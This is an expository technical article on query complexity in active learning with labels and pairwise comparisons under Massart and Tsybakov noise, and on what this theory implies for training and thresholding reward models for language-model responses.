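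The learner also has to choose its questions. Hopkins and colleagues prove that a passive learner needs on the order of 1/ε random items, even if it receives every label and comparison among them. A small region near the edge of the data can contain all the unacceptable answers, and comparisons can't reveal this until the sample includes an item from that region. A team that trains on comparisons it collected in advance is a passive learner in this sense.

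### Answering correctly or not at all

A learner that works by deduction can answer "I don't know" unless an item's label follows from what it knows. Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan proposed this standard in the late 1980s under the name "reliable and probably useful" learning. It is stronger than a low error rate because the learner must never be wrong, and ε now limits the share of items on which it abstains. Researchers had largely given up on the idea by the early 1990s, after Jyrki Kivinen showed that even simple classes such as rectangles needed exponentially many labels.

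Halfspaces illustrate why labels are a poor basis for certainty. If every label so far is positive, the learner can be sure only of items inside the convex hull of the labelled ones (the smallest convex shape that contains them), because a flat boundary could separate any item outside the hull from the labelled ones. In high dimensions, even a large sample leaves much of the space outside its hull.

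*Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2020) proves that no finite number of labels is enough to classify points on a circle with a guarantee that every answer is right. Suppose the rule rejects a single point. However many labels the learner requests, it will almost certainly receive only positive ones, and any point it has not asked about could be the rejected one. If it accepted everything, its error rate would be zero, because a single point has zero length, but it could not guarantee that every answer was right. Comparisons show which points lie closer to the rejected one. The learner can use them to narrow the search to a short arc, accept everything outside it, and abstain on the arc.

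A gap between the items and the boundary makes the number of labels needed finite, but it can still be large. If the items cluster around the corners of a d-dimensional cube and the rule cuts off one corner, a learner that uses only labels needs at least 2^(d−1) of them, which is more than 500,000 for d = 20. With comparisons, the number of questions needed is polynomial in d.

To extend the guarantee to halfspaces in any dimension, Hopkins, Kane and Lovett replaced the worst case in the definition of inference dimension with a probability. The average inference dimension is a function g(n) that bounds the chance that n random items include none whose label follows from the rest. For halfspaces with comparisons, g(n) falls extremely fast, roughly as 2^(−n²/(d·log d)), if the data meet two conditions up to a change of coordinates:

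- The share of items farther than dα from the centre is at most a constant times 1/α, so few items are very remote.
- The share of items within α of any flat boundary is at most a constant times α, so no thin slab contains much of the data.

Normal distributions and uniform distributions over convex shapes satisfy both conditions, as do some distributions with fat tails. The proof sets aside the one-third of items closest to the boundary and the one-third farthest from it. The remaining items' distances from the boundary are then similar enough for the earlier bound based on η to apply.

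The table gives the resulting number of questions when items are spread evenly through a ball and the learner chooses what to ask. The label-only entries are lower bounds and omit factors that depend only on d.

| Guarantee | Labels only | Labels and comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| At most a share ε wrong | (1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1)) | d·log(1/ε) |
| None wrong, at most a share ε unanswered | (1/ε)^((d−1)/2) | d·log²(1/ε) |

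With labels only and d = 11, a learner that must never be wrong needs 32 times as many queries each time ε is halved. With comparisons, the number of queries it needs exceeds that of ordinary learning by only one logarithmic factor.

### Massart noise on both kinds of answer

All of these deductions assume correct answers. If annotators had wrongly ranked q below p and r in the plane example, the learner could have accepted an answer that the true rule rejects, and the procedure would not have corrected the mistake. Kane and colleagues left noisy comparisons as an open problem and suggested the Bradley–Terry model as one way to describe them.

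Hopkins and colleagues solved the problem for Massart noise with the same λ for labels and comparisons. The guarantee has to be slightly weaker. With probability at least 1 − δ, every label the learner gives agrees with h\*, and the learner abstains on at most a fraction ε of items.

They also assume that an annotator who answers a question wrongly will give the same wrong answer if asked again, so the learner can't remove errors by repeating questions and has to use other items to check each answer. This is why the theorem requires a continuous distribution. If one item made up a large share of the data, its single label could be wrong and the learner might have no way to find out.

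The method first sorts a sample with Mark Braverman and Elchanan Mossel's algorithm, which looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons. If every comparison is equally likely to be wrong and all rankings are equally likely beforehand, this is the maximum-likelihood ranking, meaning the one that makes the observed answers most probable. Braverman and Mossel proved that, for a fixed λ, the sort needs only O(n log n) comparisons and, with high probability, puts every item within O(log n) places of its true position.

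This ranking may put neighbours in the wrong order, but it almost certainly orders distant items correctly, so the learner bases its deductions only on items that are far apart. It treats the threshold as one more item in the ranking, since a label amounts to a comparison with the threshold. It then draws new items, places each one by comparing it with whole blocks of ranked items and taking the majority result, and keeps a subset whose members are far apart in the ranking. The labels and comparisons within this subset are almost certainly correct, so the learner can deduce further labels as if there were no noise. It repeats the procedure on the items whose labels it has not yet deduced.

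For a class with inference dimension k, the number of questions is on the order of

k · (1/λ^10) · log(1/ε),

up to factors that depend on the allowed failure probabilities and smaller logarithmic terms. For halfspaces on well-behaved data, d replaces k and the last factor becomes log³(1/ε). The logarithmic dependence on 1/ε therefore survives noise in both kinds of answer, which Xu and colleagues' method does not offer, because it needs comparison errors to become rarer as ε shrinks.

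The bound on the number of comparisons includes a factor of 1/λ^10, because the sample must contain on the order of k/λ^5 items and each takes on the order of 1/λ^5 comparisons to place. If annotators are right at least 90% of the time (λ = 0.4), the factor is about 10,000. At 75% (λ = 0.25) it is about a million, and at 60% it is ten billion. At 75%, this factor alone exceeds 1/ε unless ε is below one in a million. The bound on running time is even worse. It is a polynomial whose degree grows like 1/λ^5, which is about 1,000 at 75%. These are upper bounds, and a better algorithm might lower them, but they give no reason to expect a saving at realistic error rates.

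### Tsybakov noise and the value of near-ties

In Hopkins and colleagues' model of Tsybakov noise, the probability that a comparison is correct exceeds 1/2, close to a tie, by an amount proportional to the score difference raised to the power κ − 1. Labels follow the same rule, with the distance from the threshold in place of the score difference, so κ′ = κ. The Bradley–Terry model is the case κ = 2 for comparisons, because the higher-scoring item wins with probability of about 1/2 plus a quarter of the score difference when that difference is small.

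The maximum-likelihood ranking is unreliable when many items have nearly the same score, because comparisons among them are close to coin flips. The learner can detect such items by searching its sample for groups in which every item wins about half of its comparisons with the others. If the scores in a group differed clearly, the items near the bottom would win less often.

If it finds no such group, most pairs have clear differences and it can sort as before, although items may now move by about n^(3/4) places instead of log n. For 10,000 items, that is roughly 1,000 places instead of about ten.

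If the learner does find a group of items with nearly equal scores, it can use them to infer the labels of other items. If a and b have almost the same score, then so must 2b − a, which lies as far beyond b as a lies before it. If the group is far enough from the threshold, all three items have the same label, which the learner can find by a majority vote over the group. If the group's labels split almost evenly, the group is probably too close to the threshold, and the learner infers nothing from it.

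To find these groups, the learner must check every subset of a certain size, which takes exponential time. The number of questions also becomes polynomial in 1/ε, on the order of (1/ε)^(14(κ−1)). At κ = 2, each halving of ε multiplies this bound by 16,384. Xu and colleagues' efficient method for halfspaces has an exponent of only 2(κ−1), but it allows the learner some errors and requires nearly perfect comparisons.

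Some polynomial dependence on 1/ε is unavoidable. Hopkins and colleagues consider two parallel boundaries separated by a strip that contains about a fraction 2ε of the items. To label all but a fraction ε of the items correctly, the learner has to determine which boundary is true. Every label and comparison has nearly the same probabilities under both, so each answer provides little evidence. The learner needs at least on the order of (1/ε)^(κ−1) questions for κ between 1 and 2, and 1/ε for larger κ. At κ = 2, this leaves a wide gap between the lower bound of 1/ε and the upper bound of (1/ε)^14.

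Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the main advantage of comparisons under this kind of noise is "their added reliability". They say their bound improves on label-only learning only for 1 < κ < 15/14. For halfspaces with κ below 2, Hanneke and Yang's method needs on the order of 1/e labels to reach excess error e, and 14(κ−1) is below 1 only if κ is below 15/14. This comparison treats excess error and the share of wrong items as the same quantity. Converting between them raises the limit only slightly, from 15/14 to 14/13.

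In practice, such a narrow range is almost the same as Massart noise. At κ = 15/14, with the smallest constant that the condition allows, fewer than one item in a billion gets its majority answer less than 60% of the time. Comparing the two bounds this way also leaves out the number of dimensions, d. The bound with comparisons grows at least as fast as d^11, while the label-only bound grows in proportion to d. With d = 10 and κ close to 1, the bound with comparisons would be smaller only for ε below about one in ten billion. However, the label-only method does not guarantee that every label it gives is correct, and Hopkins and colleagues doubt that it could do so in high dimensions without many more labels.

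## How much comparison error the savings tolerate

ADGAC's guarantee holds only if comparisons almost never rank an unacceptable answer above an acceptable one. Xu and colleagues require

ν′ ≤ C · ε^(2κ) · δ,

where C is a constant. Suppose a team accepts wrong final labels on 10% of its answers (ε = 0.1) and a 5% risk of missing that target (δ = 0.05). Leaving C aside, ν′ can be at most 5 in 10,000 under Massart noise (κ = 1) and 5 in a million at κ = 2. The constant makes the limits stricter still. In the proof, C is at most 1/32, and at κ = 2 it is at most about 1/33,000. The two limits then fall to about 16 in a million and 1.5 in ten billion.

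A NeurIPS 2017 reviewer found this condition troubling, writing that Xu and colleagues present noise tolerance as their main advance over earlier work, but that their result does not apply once the noise passes a limit that depends on ε and even on δ. At κ = 2, a team that wants to halve its share of wrong labels must cut its comparison error to one-sixteenth.

It is also hard to confirm that comparisons are this accurate. To be 95% sure that ν′ is below 5 in 10,000, a team would have to check about 6,000 random pairs against trusted labels and find no errors. That could take 12,000 labels, more than ADGAC saves in the example of 1,000 answers.

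### Where the limit comes from

The counting argument for ADGAC's groups implies that misordered pairs can do harm once their number is proportional to the square of the group size, or about ε² of all pairs.

When labels are close to coin flips, fewer misordered pairs are enough to do harm. If the labels in a group favour the right answer by a margin of only ε^(κ−1), misplaced items that make up a similar share of the group can cancel that margin. This multiplies the number of pairs needed to do harm by ε^(2κ−2), and multiplying that by the earlier factor of ε² gives ε^(2κ).

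The factor δ arises because Ailon and Mohri's theorem about Quicksort gives only the average number of misordered pairs. Xu and colleagues turn the average into a guarantee with Markov's inequality, under which a quantity that can't be negative exceeds 20 times its average at most 5% of the time. To be 95% sure of staying below the harmful number of misordered pairs, they need the average to be at most a twentieth of that number.

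The reviewer also objected that the paper treats judgments of overlapping pairs as independent. An annotator who misreads answer A may well misjudge both A against B and A against C. This objection has little force against the sorting step, because averages add up and Markov's inequality holds whether or not the errors are independent.

Xu and colleagues discuss independence in connection with a different problem, which is that ADGAC's output labels depend on one another, while the usual analysis of the outer learner assumes independent labels. For A²-ADGAC, they avoid this problem by bounding the errors on the whole sample at once. For Margin-ADGAC, they separate the errors ADGAC introduces from those the learned boundary would make on correct labels.

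### Why ν′ differs from annotator disagreement

Annotators can disagree often while ν′ stays low. Only pairs with one acceptable and one unacceptable answer count towards ν′, and these make up at most half of random pairs. They also tend to be easier to judge than other pairs, because the two answers' scores are usually farther apart.

For example, suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, true scores are spread evenly between −3 and 3, and answers with positive scores are acceptable. If the acceptable answer in a mixed pair has score x and the unacceptable one has score −y, an annotator picks the wrong one with probability 1/(1 + e^(x+y)). Averaging over random pairs gives

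ν′ = (1/18) ∫₀³ ∫₀³ 1/(1 + e^(x+y)) dx dy ≈ 0.040.

This calculation and those below for the same example are not from the literature. With these scores, two annotators disagree on about 26% of random pairs, and a single annotator picks the lower-scoring answer about 19% of the time. The error rate is 29% for pairs within one class but 8% for mixed pairs. Mixed pairs are half of the total, so ν′ is 4%.

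Even 4% is about 80 times the limit for κ = 1 and 8,000 times the limit for κ = 2, ignoring constant factors. In a list of 1,000 answers, Quicksort would on average put about 20,000 mixed pairs in the wrong order, and 625 can be enough to reverse the majorities of two groups. The search might still succeed if the errors were scattered across the list, but the proof makes no assumption about where they fall.

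The opposite case is also possible. If all annotators share a mistaken preference, they never disagree, but ν′ can be large.

### When comparisons follow the wrong score

Xu and colleagues call their limit "rather small" and prove that part of it is unavoidable. They consider comparisons that are perfectly consistent but follow a score that differs from the true one.

A 1% error rate in comparisons can lead to a 10% error rate in labels. Suppose that, in the true ranking of 1,000 answers, 100 barely unacceptable answers lie just below the threshold and 100 barely acceptable ones just above it. The annotators' score alternates between the two sets but keeps the order within each. About half of the 10,000 pairs with one answer from each set are then in the wrong order, and these make up about 1% of all pairs in the list. Wherever the learner puts the threshold within this block of 200 answers,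 it mislabels about 100 of them, because moving the threshold up by two places corrects one label and spoils another.

If comparisons follow a score with error rate ν′, the best threshold on that score can mislabel a share of items as large as √ν′, but no larger. This requires only that the scores vary continuously and that each class makes up at least a share √ν′ of the items. A learner that uses labels only to find a threshold therefore needs ν′ ≤ ε² to guarantee an error of at most ε. If the 4% error rate in the Bradley–Terry example came from a consistently wrong score, the learner could mislabel up to 20% of items, however many labels it used to place the threshold.

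For κ = 1, this lower bound matches ADGAC's limit except for the constant and the factor δ. For κ = 2 and ε = 0.1, there is a gap even if we ignore the constant and δ. The lower bound rules out only values of ν′ above 1 in 100, while ADGAC requires ν′ to be at most 1 in 10,000. Xu and colleagues do not establish how much of this gap a better algorithm could close.

A learner could avoid the theorem's limit by using labels for more than finding the threshold. In the example, if it knew which 200 answers were mixed up, it could ask seven annotators to label each of them. With annotators who are right 75% of the time, those 1,400 labels would reduce the errors from about 100 to about 14. Another reviewer asked for a full account of how the number of labels needed rises as comparisons become less informative, but the paper doesn't give one.

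### Voting on each comparison

Quicksort compares each pair at most once. The first reviewer noted that the paper does not specify whether a learner may repeat a comparison, although repeating one would seem to help. If the annotators err independently and each is right with probability 1/2 + λ, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a majority of k annotators is wrong to e^(−2kλ²). For λ = 0.25, 61 votes reduce this limit to 5 in 10,000. The inequality overestimates the chance of error, and an exact calculation shows that 39 votes are enough.

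With 61 votes per comparison, sorting 1,000 answers takes about 670,000 votes instead of 11,000. With one vote per comparison, ADGAC was cheaper than having seven annotators label each answer if a vote cost less than about 60% of what a label costs. With 61 votes, that limit falls to about 1%.

If annotators are equally reliable on every pair, each further tenfold reduction in the error rate takes only about 18 more votes. But in the Bradley–Terry model, annotators choose almost at random on some mixed pairs, so voting barely reduces the error on those pairs. For scores spread evenly between −3 and 3, k votes reduce ν′ to about 1/(18k), so a tenfold reduction takes ten times as many votes. The table shows the votes needed for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, again omitting the constant C.

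| κ | Limit on ν′ | Votes per comparison if annotators are right 75% of the time on every pair | Votes per comparison in the Bradley–Terry example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 in 10,000 | 61 | about 110 |
| 2 | 5 in a million | 98 | about 11,000 |
| 3 | 5 in 100 million | 135 | about 1.1 million |

Both columns assume independent errors. If most annotators share a mistake, for instance because they favour longer answers, more votes only make the wrong result more certain. If the majority is wrong on even one mixed pair in 500, and half of all pairs are mixed, voting can't bring ν′ below 1 in 1,000, which is twice the limit for κ = 1.

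### Learning from a crowd

Voting takes fewer queries when the learner collects more votes on some items than on others. Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017) study this for labels alone in *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*. In their basic setting, a clear majority of annotators, say 70%, always label correctly, and the rest may give any answer. The learner can ask any number of different annotators about the same item.

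If the learner takes a majority vote on every label before it starts learning, the number of votes per item grows with the size of the dataset, because every majority has to be right. When 75% of annotators are perfect and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 80 votes per item for 1,000 items and 135 for a million. Awasthi and colleagues alternate between labelling and learning instead, which keeps the average number of votes per item constant.

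Zeng and Shen (2022), in *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd with Pairwise Comparisons*, add comparisons to this setting. They start with a simple method that sorts the items with Quicksort, then finds the threshold by labeling single items. Several annotators vote on each comparison and each label. For 1,000 answers and annotators who are right 75% of the time, their formulas give about 160 votes per comparison and 50 per label. Counting every vote, sorting takes about 1.75 million comparisons, and finding the threshold takes about 500 labels. The number of comparisons per item grows with the square of the logarithm of the list's length, because the sort and the voting each contribute a factor of that logarithm.

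Their main algorithm removes this growth by training three classifiers and combining them by majority vote. If each is wrong on at most a share p of the items in its own training distribution, the majority is wrong on at most 3p² − 2p³ of all items. With p = 5%, that is 0.7%. Each classifier can therefore be fairly inaccurate, so the learner only has to sort small samples to train it.

The second classifier is the expensive one. Half of its training data must be items that the first classifier gets wrong, and these are rare. To find them, the learner proceeds as follows:

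1. It sorts and labels a small sample, and picks out the highest-ranked unacceptable answer and the lowest-ranked acceptable one.
2. It takes each answer from a much larger sample and asks one annotator after another to compare it with these two.
3. It stops as soon as the majority so far supports the first classifier's label. The first classifier is usually right, so most answers take only a few comparisons.
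4. If the majority never supports that label, the learner treats the answer as one of the first classifier's mistakes.

The third classifier then trains on items about which the first two disagree.

The number of labels now grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, whereas the method of Awasthi and colleagues needs a number proportional to d/ε. The number of comparisons is within a constant factor of the number of correct labels an ordinary learner would need, provided ε is small enough for the class (roughly 0.2% or less for d = 100). The total number of questions does not fall, and Zeng and Shen cite lower bounds by Kane and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues as evidence that it generally can't.

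This setting tolerates far more error in single comparisons than ADGAC does. If 30% of annotators answer adversarially and half of all pairs are mixed, ν′ can be as high as 15% before voting. The method tolerates this much error because it assumes that most annotators are right about every pair. That assumption rules out near-ties on which annotators split evenly and mistakes that most annotators share.

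When perfect annotators are in the minority, Awasthi and colleagues let the learner ask a trusted expert about a few items and rely on annotators whose answers match the expert's. If 40% of annotators are perfect, one such question is enough, and if 10% are, at most 20 are needed. When no annotator is perfect, learning an accurate classifier can be as hard as learning with adversarial noise. The learner can still identify the good annotators if they are in the majority, each errs on at most a share ε of items, and the others each err on at least 4ε.

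### Comparing each item with many others

A learner can rank items by how often each one wins against many different opponents, instead of asking many people about the same pair. *Thresholding Bandit Problem with Both Duels and Pulls* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a later paper with the same first author, takes this approach. Its only assumption about comparisons is that every positive item has a higher win rate against random opponents than every negative item. Suppose annotators pick the better answer only 60% of the time, whatever the pair. If half of the answers are acceptable, ν′ is 20%, but the assumption holds because better answers still win more often.

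The Rank-Search algorithm compares each item with random others, ranks the items by win rate, and requests labels to find the threshold. It then labels every item whose win rate is clearly above or below the threshold and repeats the procedure more precisely on the rest. It therefore uses few comparisons to order items far from the threshold.

In the Bradley–Terry example, this kind of averaging works well at a ν′ of 4%. If the learner compares each answer with 20 random others and ranks the answers by wins, only about 10% of answers are on the wrong side of the true threshold on average. For 1,000 answers, that takes 20,000 comparisons, while sorting with 110 votes per comparison takes 1.2 million. The gap arises because ADGAC's limit allows for errors in the worst possible places, whereas Bradley–Terry errors are random and largely cancel out. Reducing the share of misplaced answers to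 1% would still take about 2,000 comparisons per answer.

Win rates don't correct a consistently wrong score, because they reproduce its errors. In the shuffled-deck example, some barely unacceptable answers win more often than some barely acceptable ones, which violates the assumption.

In simulations, Rank-Search needed far fewer labels than methods that use labels alone. Methods that first ranked every item and then searched for the threshold did badly. In one setting they used hundreds of millions of comparisons to rank 20 items, because some items were almost equal and hard to tell apart.

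The saving in labels was smaller on a collection of 491 texts with reading levels from 1 to 12, where the task was to find those at level 7 or above. Xu, Chen and colleagues simulated labels that were positive 54% of the time for a level-7 text and 46% for a level-6 text. Many texts were at these two levels, and the algorithm needed many labels for them.

### Learning the comparison rule first

Xu and colleagues propose another way to handle comparison errors in an appendix to their 2017 paper. The learner first trains a classifier to predict which item in a pair the annotator will choose. Once the classifier predicts these choices accurately enough, ADGAC can sort with its predictions instead of asking annotators. The learner never has to repeat a question, so the method can work even if an annotator would give the same wrong answer each time. However, the correct answer must be more likely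 than the wrong one for every pair.

Let d′ and θ′ be the VC dimension and disagreement coefficient of the class of comparison rules. Up to logarithmic factors, a standard active learner needs about

θ′ · d′ · (1/ν′)^(2κ′−2)

comparisons to learn a rule with error ν′. Under Massart noise on comparisons (κ′ = 1), the last factor is 1 and the cost grows only with the logarithm of 1/ν′. At a limit of 5 in a million, that logarithm is about 12. In this case, the comparison errors no longer have to be rare from the start, and Xu and colleagues use the reduction to justify analysing only adversarial comparison errors in the rest of their paper.

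The number of comparisons needed rises steeply when close calls are common. Bradley–Terry comparisons typically have κ′ = 2, as noted earlier. If κ is also 2, the required ν′ is of order ε⁴δ, so the last factor is of order ε^(−8)δ^(−2). For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 40 billion, before multiplying by θ′ and d′. Learning from labels alone takes on the order of 10,000 labels at κ = 2 and d = 100.

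If we ignore δ and the complexity of the two classes, this reduction costs less than learning from labels alone only when

κ′ < 1 + (κ − 1)/(2κ).

For κ = 2, κ′ has to be below 1.25. It has to be below 1.5 at any level of label noise, so the Bradley–Terry value of 2 is always too high.

These figures are upper bounds from a generic reduction, and a method designed for the problem might do much better. The reduction requires the learned rule to be accurate on all random pairs, including those within one class, whose order ADGAC doesn't need. It also doesn't use the fact that the comparison rule and the classifier come from the same underlying score.

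The later method of Hopkins and colleagues does use that link. At κ = κ′ = 2, its bound is (1/ε)^14, even higher than the reduction's (1/ε)^8, though it gives a stricter guarantee.

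## What a reward model needs from comparisons and from absolute judgements

Unlike the methods described so far, which produce a classifier, a reward model produces a score. The label savings matter only if someone later applies a threshold to those scores, and the most common uses of reward models don't involve a threshold.

The two settings correspond as follows.

| In the theory | In reward modelling |
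|---|---|
| Item | A response together with its prompt |
| Score that orders the items | The reward |
| Comparison of any two items | Choice of the better of two responses, usually to the same prompt |
| Label | Judgement of whether one response is acceptable |
| Threshold | The reward above which responses are acceptable |
| Error: share of items on the wrong side of the threshold | Error: usually the share of pairs in the wrong order |

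The biggest mismatch is in which items get compared. ADGAC sorts a single list, so it must be able to compare any two items. Preference annotators compare responses to the same prompt, which produces many short lists with no comparisons between them.

The error measures differ too. A model that perfectly separates acceptable from unacceptable answers can be useless for ranking the acceptable ones. A model can also rank the responses to each prompt perfectly but classify them no better than chance. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and every response to an easy prompt is acceptable while no response to a hard one is. If the model gives both kinds of prompt the same distribution of scores, any threshold will misclassify half of all responses.

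### The constant that comparisons leave free

Let r(x, y) be the reward of response y to prompt x, and let c(x) be any number that depends only on the prompt. If r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), then

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on this difference, so r and r′ assign the same likelihood to any set of same-prompt comparisons, and collecting more of them cannot distinguish the two. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore advises developers to evaluate a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects, and not to treat its raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

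Choosing the best of several responses to a prompt doesn't depend on c(x), because the constant shifts all their rewards equally. In principle, reinforcement learning doesn't depend on it either. For a fixed set of prompts, the constants change the average reward of every possible language model by the same amount, so the best model stays the best. In the theory of Xu and colleagues, labels serve only to place a threshold, and neither use needs one, so there are no label savings in these cases.

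Other uses do depend on the constant, such as deciding whether to send a response or refuse, whether to abstain, or which responses from many prompts to keep as training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that routing and safety gating need an extra calibration layer to turn rewards into probabilities. In the other direction, *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that accurate absolute scores also give accurate comparison probabilities.

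### Finding the score above which answers are acceptable

Suppose a company's support assistant drafts ten responses to each of 100 questions, 1,000 in total. It should send a response only if that response is acceptable, and otherwise pass the question to a person. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume all labels and comparisons are correct.

If the rewards put all 1,000 responses on one scale, a binary search finds the threshold with ten labels. If each question has its own unknown constant, the company has 100 separate lists of ten responses. The threshold in each list has 11 possible positions, so finding it takes up to four labels, or up to 400 for all the questions. Even if the company only wants to know whether the top response to each question is acceptable, it needs 100 labels. The number of labels therefore grows in proportion to the number of questions instead of the logarithm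 of the number of responses.

New questions make the problem harder because they arrive without labels, so the company has to predict c(x) from the question itself. If c(x) can be any function of the prompt, same-prompt comparisons contain no information about it. The company must then learn c(x) from labels, and the number it needs depends on how complex c(x) may be. The label count therefore includes the factor d that comparisons had removed, but d now measures only the complexity of c(x) rather than that of the whole reward.

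The two-question theory applies directly to this task. The company wants a classifier, can get comparisons, and has a standard of acceptability that someone can use to label a response. However, it has no way to join its 100 lists.

### What reward models learn about the constant anyway

The proof assumes that the reward model can represent any c(x). Real reward models compute every score from features shared across prompts. If comparisons teach a model that unsupported claims lower the reward, it will probably give all ten responses low scores when they all contain such claims. A defender of comparisons can argue that this determines much of c(x) without any absolute judgements.

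*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) provides good evidence for this. It used six open reward models to select the best 30% of 1,512 responses to 378 prompts. Annotators had rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. A random selection would average 2.83, and the models' selections averaged between 3.20 and 3.33. *Poolwise* then subtracted from each score the model's average score for other responses to the same prompt. This did not change any ranking within a prompt, but the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The two largest falls were for models trained on pairwise preferences. These models had learned something about which prompts had good responses, even though their loss did not require it.

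However, the models had not learned enough to match selection by the ratings themselves, which would give an average of 3.73. Most of each model's shortfall, 0.36 to 0.48 points, came from choosing too many responses to some prompts and too few to others. Ranking errors within prompts accounted for about 0.04 to 0.06 points. Selection by the ratings benefits from the noise in single ratings, so no real model could recover the whole shortfall.

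Absolute ratings recovered part of it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models that differed only in whether they had the average rating of each prompt's responses as a target. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model with this target selected responses rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by the model without it. The model without it ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better, with 76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%, so a team that chose between the two by pairwise accuracy would have picked the worse model for selecting responses.

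Absolute quality also matters when developers choose which comparisons to train on. *AIR* (2025) compares sets of preference pairs with similar score differences but different absolute scores, such as 9 against 7 and 3 against 1. The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Training on pairs whose better response scored at least 8 gave an overall benchmark score 9.35 points higher than training on pairs whose better response scored 6 or less.

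### Comparing answers with a refusal

Comparisons can also show whether a system should answer a prompt, as long as refusing is one of the options compared. Let y₀ be a standard refusal. The difference r(x, y) − r(x, y₀) doesn't contain c(x), so the system can send a response y whenever y has a higher reward than y₀.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) applies this idea to legal questions. The dataset combines 100 questions with six retrieval variants, which supply different documents as context. An attempted answer ranks above abstention if the documents are enough to answer the question, and below it if they aren't. The procedure keeps 1,220 preference pairs from 3,600 comparisons and discards the ties.

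In the theory's terms, though, comparing a response with a refusal counts as asking for a label, because the annotator has to decide whether the response is good enough to send. Comparing two attempted answers doesn't show whether either is good enough. In the legal dataset, a rule even derives the preferences from judgements about each response, such as whether it is correct and whether the documents support it. Comparing responses with refusals lets developers use their usual training loss, but it doesn't reduce the number of absolute judgements they need.

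### Comparisons across prompts

Annotators could instead compare a response to one prompt with a response to another. The answer then depends on c(x₁) − c(x₂), so it provides information about the constants. With enough of these comparisons, only one unknown constant remains for the whole dataset. In the support example, the company could sort all 1,000 responses into one list and find the threshold with ten labels instead of 400. It would still need those ten labels because comparisons alone cannot locate the threshold.

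*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives a second reason to compare across prompts. Responses to different prompts usually differ more in reward than responses to the same prompt, so annotators should order them correctly more often. In one example, rewards for each prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and annotators order 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If differences between prompts double the overall standard deviation, the formula used in that example gives 77.8% for cross-prompt pairs. The paper's general theorem covers any symmetric, single-peaked distribution of rewards, provided that accuracy depends only on the reward gap and rises more and more slowly as the gap grows.

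Sun and colleagues also train classifiers that treat each comparison as two labels, "won" for one response and "lost" for the other. This doesn't recover the constant if all comparisons are within prompts, because half of each prompt's labels are wins whether its responses are all excellent or all poor. If the comparisons are across prompts, good responses to easy prompts win more often, and the labels reflect absolute quality.

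In experiments with six language models and two datasets, reward models trained on 40,000 cross-prompt comparisons were better at picking the best of 500 responses than those trained on same-prompt comparisons. The advantage was largest when the responses in each same-prompt pair were of similar quality, and it mostly disappeared when each pair consisted of the best and worst of ten responses. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) let an algorithm choose which pairs to ask about and found that cross-prompt comparisons usually made annotation more efficient in that setting as well. One reason may be that there are more pairs to choose from, since 500 prompts with ten responses each give 22,500 same-prompt pairs but about 12 million cross-prompt ones.

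In both studies, the researchers simulated the annotators with existing reward models, which can always put two responses on the same scale, but people may not be able to do this. It is unclear what would make a poem better than an explanation of a tax rule, and two annotators might interpret the question differently. Shen and colleagues say that cross-prompt comparison assumes a single reward that applies to all prompts, and that it may fail if the reward changes so sharply between prompts that what is learned from one doesn't apply to the next. The approach therefore looks most promising for sets of similar prompts, such as questions to the same support desk.

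### Anchor labels

Fixing the constant directly takes absolute judgements. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, add them to a reward model that gives each response two numbers, a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. The second number represents how much people's opinions of the response vary. A Bradley–Terry model can represent a split vote only by a small reward gap, whether the two responses are much the same or people have strong and opposite views about them. In the new model, the probability that annotators prefer response 1 is

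Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

This probability stays the same if we add a constant to every r or multiply every r and s by the same positive number. Comparisons therefore determine neither the level nor the scale of the rewards. If all comparisons are within prompts, the level and scale can both differ from prompt to prompt.

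Fang and colleagues fix them with two thresholds, τ₁ < τ₂, and a label for each response on each threshold. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the response exceeds τ₁ and τ₂, and let z₁ and z₂ be the values for which Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

For example, suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response exceeds the lower one 90% of the time and the upper one 30% of the time. Then z₁ = 1.28 and z₂ = −0.52, which gives s = 1.11 and r = 0.42. One threshold would fix the level but not the scale, because multiplying s and r − τ by the same number changes neither the label probabilities nor the comparisons.

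The two label probabilities determine r and s without any comparisons. Fang and colleagues prove an error bound for their training method with separate terms for the two kinds of data, so extra comparisons can't make up for too few labels. Their theorem shows that labels provide information that comparisons lack, but it doesn't show that comparisons reduce the number of labels needed. It assumes that opinions of each response are normally distributed and that r and s are smooth functions of the response's features.

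In the experiments on real preference data, the anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, not from humans. Thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the resulting scores separated the better responses in the dataset from the worse ones, but they didn't show which responses were acceptable.

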